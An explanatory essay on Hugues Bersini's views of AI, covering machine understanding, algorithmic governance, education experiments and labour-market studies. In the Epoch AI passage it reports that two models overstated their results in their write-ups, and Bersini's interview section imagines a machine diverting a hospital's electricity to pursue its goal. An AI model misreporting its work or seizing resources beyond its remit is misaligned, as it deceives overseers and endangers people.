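Bersini ends his "obese parrot" lecture by describing AI as an infallible doctor, an irreproachable driver and the best forecaster of economic upheavals. He offers no evidence for these claims, and none of them was true by 2023. In his 2018 Senate slides, he also called the blockchain, a shared ledger that works without a central authority, "incorruptible" and "invulnerable". Two years earlier, an attacker had exploited a flaw in the code of The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, and taken about 3.6 million units of Ethereum's currency. Bersini's doubts are about whether machines understand, and he has himself contributed to the hype about what computing can do for society.

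Bersini's Senate slides list "superintelligent" computing among the opportunities of the age. In the lecture, he says that we live in an era of computer super-intelligence and that this era faces extinction, but the dangers he has in mind include climate change, inequality and economic crises. He presents AI as the solution. He doesn't discuss the worry that a machine far more capable than people might escape their control.

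That worry made the front pages in late March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Perrigo (2023) reported it for Time in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*. Lovens (2023), in *Des risques majeurs pour l'humanité*, recalls that La Libre revealed the suicide of a Belgian man that same week, after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. About fifty Belgian academics, whom Lovens doesn't name, called for a stronger version of the AI Act, the European law then under negotiation.

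Marco Dorigo, who runs IRIDIA with Bersini, signed the letter calling for a pause. He told Ruidant that AI could be dangerous without control, but that nobody would stop its rise and the letter was meant to alert the press, politicians and the public. Bersini was not among the three researchers Ruidant interviewed, and it is unclear whether he supported the letter.

### "Algocratie" and AI in public decisions

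In the lecture's last pages, Bersini argues that the world has become too complex for human leaders to manage alone. He says AI can collect data, build models from them, simulate alternative futures and pick the best options. He even imagines it taking control of our lives and steering them towards greater social harmony.

Bersini's lecture *Algocratie* centres on the difference between algorithms that advise people and algorithms that constrain them, according to the summary in *Hugues Bersini, Algocratie* (Erraji, 2023). A driver can ignore the road a navigation app suggests, but a loan applicant cannot ignore a rejection by a bank's scoring program. Because constraining algorithms need some legitimacy, Bersini proposes Citicode, a project in which citizens help design and write them.

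In his Senate slides, Bersini illustrates how this might work with an app that plans journeys combining several means of transport and aims to reconcile personal interest and social harmony "in a single cost function". Suppose the app counts each minute of travel as €0.20, then adds the fare or fuel and a charge p for each kilogram of carbon dioxide. A 25-minute drive with €4 of fuel and 2 kg of emissions costs €9 + 2p. A 35-minute train journey with a €3 ticket and 0.3 kg of emissions costs €10 + 0.3p. The app recommends the car if p is zero, but if p is €1, the car costs €11 and the train €10.30, so it recommends the train.

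The only political choice is the value of p, and no amount of data can determine the correct one. Bersini seems to recognise this, because he wants three groups to develop such software in the open: experts whom their peers recognise as neutral, citizens drawn by lot, and elected politicians to settle ideological conflicts. He accepts that the algorithms will restrict people's freedom, if people agree to it and everyone benefits.

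Before Bersini spoke at the March 2024 seminar, Flore had warned about this general approach, without mentioning *Algocratie*. Following the writer Evgeny Morozov, he said that people who treat social problems as technical ones take them out of politics and settle them with code. He also cited the Belgian scholars Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns, who argue that digital technologies give an illusion of objectivity. Bersini's panels partly answer this objection, at least if citizens and politicians can really change the code and don't just approve what the experts have written.

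Bersini can consistently think that AI understands nothing and want it to help govern when the AI is something like the journey planner. A thermostat keeps a room warm without understanding heat, and software whose rules citizens have debated and written down is conscious AI, the kind Bersini trusts. His position is harder to defend when he relies on models that learn to predict from masses of data. A government usually wants to know not only what will happen next but also what would happen if it raised a tax or closed a road, and past data may mislead it because people adapt. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection to statistical models of the economy in 1976. It is close to Bersini's own point about the physicist with the cameras, but he doesn't apply it to his plans for government.

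### The results of 2026

Bersini says that learned systems offer no explicit chain of reasoning, only an engineer's performance. In November 2026, one of them helped produce a very long chain of reasoning, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof after finding it with the company's model Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, according to their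 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

In Bersini's terms, Claude is unconscious AI, and Lean's checker is about as conscious as software gets, since it accepts a step only if an explicit rule allows it. The two traditions, which he describes as suspicious of each other, were combined here. His question about what a science gains from such a result is still a good one, because nobody can read 17 million lines. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), also confirmed a version of 76,000 lines, which is more than 200 times shorter but still enormous. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but how well they understand why will depend on the ideas they can extract from the proof.

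In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. It got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers were at first marked wrong because of mistakes in the human solutions. Unlike Vafa's orbit network, which was trained only on positions, a language model is trained on centuries of physicists' writing and equations, so it starts with the laws that Bersini wanted engineers to install by hand. It can evidently apply them to problems it hasn't seen before. However, the problems were well defined, so a person had already found a question worth asking.

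Models have had more trouble when they have to come up with the method themselves. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. This is the kind of situation where Bersini says people drop their habits and start to deliberate. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups, which gives some support to his complaint that such systems don't question their own work. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

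## What does Bersini expect AI to do to education and work?

Bersini has said less about schools and jobs than about machine understanding, and with less certainty. His views have to be pieced together from an interview from early 2026 and the headline of a 2024 newspaper article. The question bears on his own work, because he teaches programming, which language models are unusually good at. According to IRIDIA, he teaches C++, Java, Kotlin and Python, as well as AI, to ULB's engineering and business students.

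### ChatGPT's IQ and our own

Le Monde asked in its headline whether we will put up with ChatGPT's IQ growing endlessly at the expense of ours. De Lièvre (2024), in *Quels enjeux pour quelle(s) IA(s)*, lists the article under Bersini's name on a slide with Anne Cordier's book on children and screens and a 2020 work by Michel Desmurget, a neuroscientist who holds that screens damage children's intelligence. Newspapers usually write their own headlines, so this one is weak evidence of what Bersini believes.

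It also combines two separate claims, that chatbots are becoming more capable and that people are becoming less capable as a result. The first is true, but "IQ" is a loose way to describe it. IQ measures how a person scores relative to other people. Test-makers set the average at 100 and count each standard deviation as 15 points. A chatbot doesn't belong to that population, and its training text may have included similar puzzles. As for the second claim, test scores were already falling in some countries before chatbots were widely used. In *Flynn Effect and Its Reversal Are Both Environmentally Caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found a decline among Norwegian conscripts born after the mid-1970s. The decline appeared even between brothers, so something in their surroundings must have changed.

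Bersini was more cautious in the interview, which appeared in *Décoder l'IA, reprendre le contrôle* (2026), an issue of the quarterly on economic alternatives published by Gresea, a Brussels research group. When the interviewer asked where AI could do most for the common good, Bersini put medicine first. On education he said only that we shall see, because we are in the middle of a tsunami and he doesn't know whether young people will benefit from this AI or suffer its consequences. He didn't discuss examinations or how to teach programming.

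His uncertainty about education is part of a darker view of AI than the one in *Retour vers demain*, which presented AI as the answer to the world's crises. He told Gresea that he no longer wants to promote AI for the energy transition, because the new generative systems, which produce text and images, are an ecological catastrophe. When the interviewer raised the call for a pause in the race to general AI, he said he shares the analysis of Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two prominent researchers who have warned of the dangers, but he did not say whether he supports the pause. He sees loss of control as the real risk. A machine might, for example, divert a hospital's electricity to increase its own production, because that served the goal it had been given.

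### When the machine does the practice

A chatbot can weaken a skill whether or not it understands anything. A teacher who sets an equation already knows the solution and wants the pupil to learn by working it out. If a program supplies the answer, the pupil can hand in the same work without having practised. A program without understanding may do extra harm if it makes mistakes, since beginners are the least able to spot them. De Lièvre makes the related point in his slides that AI is more useful to more expert users.

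Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023, with nearly a thousand pupils, and published the results as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat a closed-book test on it. Some classes practised with their textbooks and notes, some with a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, and some with a tutoring version of the same model. Teachers had supplied the tutoring version with the correct solutions, the usual mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

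During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only their books, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. On the test, without any AI, the plain-chatbot pupils scored 17% lower than those who had used books. Many had asked the chatbot for the answer, even though it got the practice problems right only about half the time. They didn't notice that they had learned less.

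Pupils who used the tutor did about as well on the test as those with books. So the safeguards prevented the harm, but the enormous gain in practice led to no measurable improvement in test scores. We can't tell from the experiment which safeguard mattered, because the tutoring version both withheld answers from pupils and had the correct ones to work from. Newer models seldom get school mathematics wrong, which makes errors less of a problem but copying more tempting.

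Greg Kestin and colleagues got a much better result with a tutor in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025). They taught two physics lessons to 194 Harvard undergraduates. Half the students did the first lesson at home with a GPT-4 tutor and the second in a class built around group exercises, and the other half did the reverse. The median gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, and the students typically spent less time on the lesson. Instructors had written step-by-step solutions, and the tutor led students through them one step at a time. The students took the test straight after each lesson, so it's unclear how much they remembered later. Harvard students who have chosen a science course may also need less persuading to do the work than fifteen-year-olds.

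The closest evidence for Bersini's own subject comes from an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz, without the assistant, on what they had just used. Those who had coded by hand averaged 67%, compared with 50% for the others. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some people with the assistant still did well on the quiz, mostly those who asked it for explanations or asked it conceptual questions and wrote more of the code themselves. The study is small, and a quiz taken minutes later is weak evidence of skill a year later. But Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants,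 so the result runs against his employer's interest.

These experiments support the worry that people who let a chatbot do their practice learn less of what they were practising, which is a narrower worry than the one in the Le Monde headline. None of the researchers measured general intelligence or followed learners for years. Bersini's "we shall see" is a fair reading of the long-term evidence, but the short-term evidence is better than he suggests, and teachers can act on it now.

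Either way, Belgian universities have to decide how to handle AI, because their students already use it. De Lièvre cites a 2024 Digital Education Council survey of 3,839 students in 16 countries, in which 86% said they used AI in their studies. In *Prompt au changement*, published in the University of Liège's magazine LQJ, the education professor Dominique Verpoorten calls AI both an effective study partner and a source of intellectual laziness. In the Turkish classes, one version of the program made that laziness easy and another was designed to prevent it. Bersini's own university, ULB (2026), rejects both "technological solutionism" and ideological refusal in an institutional note on generative AI. It wants graduates who think critically, work independently and have mastered their discipline.

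That last aim is the hard one to examine. A fluent essay is no longer reasonable evidence that its author understood the subject. De Lièvre recommends that teachers mark the substance, since the form will now nearly always be fine, and ask students for their own arguments, but a chatbot can produce those too. An oral examination, or a programming test on a computer without an AI assistant, gives more direct evidence of what a student can do alone, but it takes more of the teacher's time.

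### Programmers and the public sector

When Gresea's interviewer asked Bersini how to train AI researchers and engineers with a strong sense of the common good, he answered that salary matters most. He said that in thirty years he has not found the best computer scientists in public administration, which offers security but pays badly. He added that this may change. Companies may need computer scientists less than before, in which case salaries will even out. An AI bubble may also burst and bring pay down.

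He qualifies each of these predictions with "perhaps", and they concern only his own profession. In the same issue, Maxime Fournes, president of the campaign group Pause AI, goes much further, warning of massive job losses that come too fast for society to adapt. Bersini sees a possible benefit in the change: public bodies could at last compete for good programmers. The gap in pay is wide at the top of the profession, where senior American engineers at OpenAI earn an average of $1.28 million a year, according to an article by Adrien Jahier in that issue.

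Money is only part of Bersini's explanation. He says private firms are more adventurous and offer more interesting problems. He knows computer scientists who joined the Brussels transport operator STIB or the national railway with bold plans for mobility, only to hear that consultants would bring in a product developed by a Japanese or Chinese company. They concluded that they might as well work for such a company. Cheaper programmers wouldn't solve that problem. Bersini also complains that administrations call in consultants by reflex and have no teams able to judge the price or quality of what they buy. They are much like the pupil with the plain chatbot, who never does the work and so can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

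He sees the same reflex in the rush to ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. He recommends a model from the French company Mistral for a parliament that wants to let the public ask questions about its official documents, though he admits the model works less well than ChatGPT. He would combine it with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches the institution's files for passages relevant to a question and the model writes an answer from them. The documents stay in-house. Bersini calls the result an excellent conversational agent, even though it uses the kind of model he called an obese parrot.

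An employer buys a result, so a lack of understanding matters only through its effect on that result. Suppose a translator charges €100 for a text and leaves a serious error in one text out of 200. A language model costs €1, a person spends €20 worth of time checking its version, and a serious error still gets through in one text out of 50. If d is the damage such an error does, the expected costs are

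- translator: 100 + 0.005 × d
- model with checking: 21 + 0.02 × d

For a leaflet, where an error costs €500, the expected total cost is €102.50 with the translator and €31 with the model. For a contract, where an error costs €50,000, it is €350 with the translator and €1,021 with the model. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a model's lack of understanding would raise its error rate, or the time someone needs to check its work, and would protect the translator's job only where mistakes are expensive.

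Workers can lose a task to AI without losing their jobs. If a program takes half as many hours to write but customers order twice as many programs, the same number of programmers will have work. Only employment data can show whether demand grows that much.

### What the labour market shows so far

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for an effect of AI on employment in the records of ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and followed monthly employment by age. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in occupations where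 people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and was absent where they mostly use it to help with tasks.

American technology companies had other reasons to stop hiring in those years, including higher interest rates and too much recruitment during the pandemic. The 13% figure comes from comparing occupations within the same firm in the same month, so a company-wide hiring freeze can't explain it. The pattern is consistent with AI as a cause but doesn't prove it, because a firm could still have cut its software projects in particular when borrowing became expensive.

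In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no measurable change in the earnings or hours of Danish workers who used chatbots, compared with those who didn't, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including programmers, teachers and journalists, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot use was common, and employers often encouraged it. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

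The two findings can both be true. An average over workers of all ages can stay flat while firms hire fewer beginners, and people who were never hired don't appear in the data as chatbot users whose pay fell. The Danish data also end in 2024, before AI agents could carry out long programming tasks by themselves. Denmark's labour market may also differ from that of the United States, though it is probably a better guide to Belgium's.

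A later American study falls between them. In *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. They found signs that young people were entering exposed occupations more slowly. The rate at which young people found such jobs fell by about 14%, but this result was barely statistically significant.

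Bersini's guess that companies will need fewer computer scientists therefore has some support for entry-level jobs in America. His prediction about pay has less support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the number of jobs changed but salaries hardly did, and the Danish records show no change in earnings either. If that continues, a Brussels administration will get more applications from young graduates, but the experienced people it has never been able to afford will cost as much as before.

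Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces book knowledge more easily than the unwritten knowledge that comes with years on the job, and that book knowledge is most of what a new graduate brings. A university programming course teaches mainly book knowledge. Graduates used to learn the rest in their first jobs, by doing the simple tasks that a firm can now give to AI.
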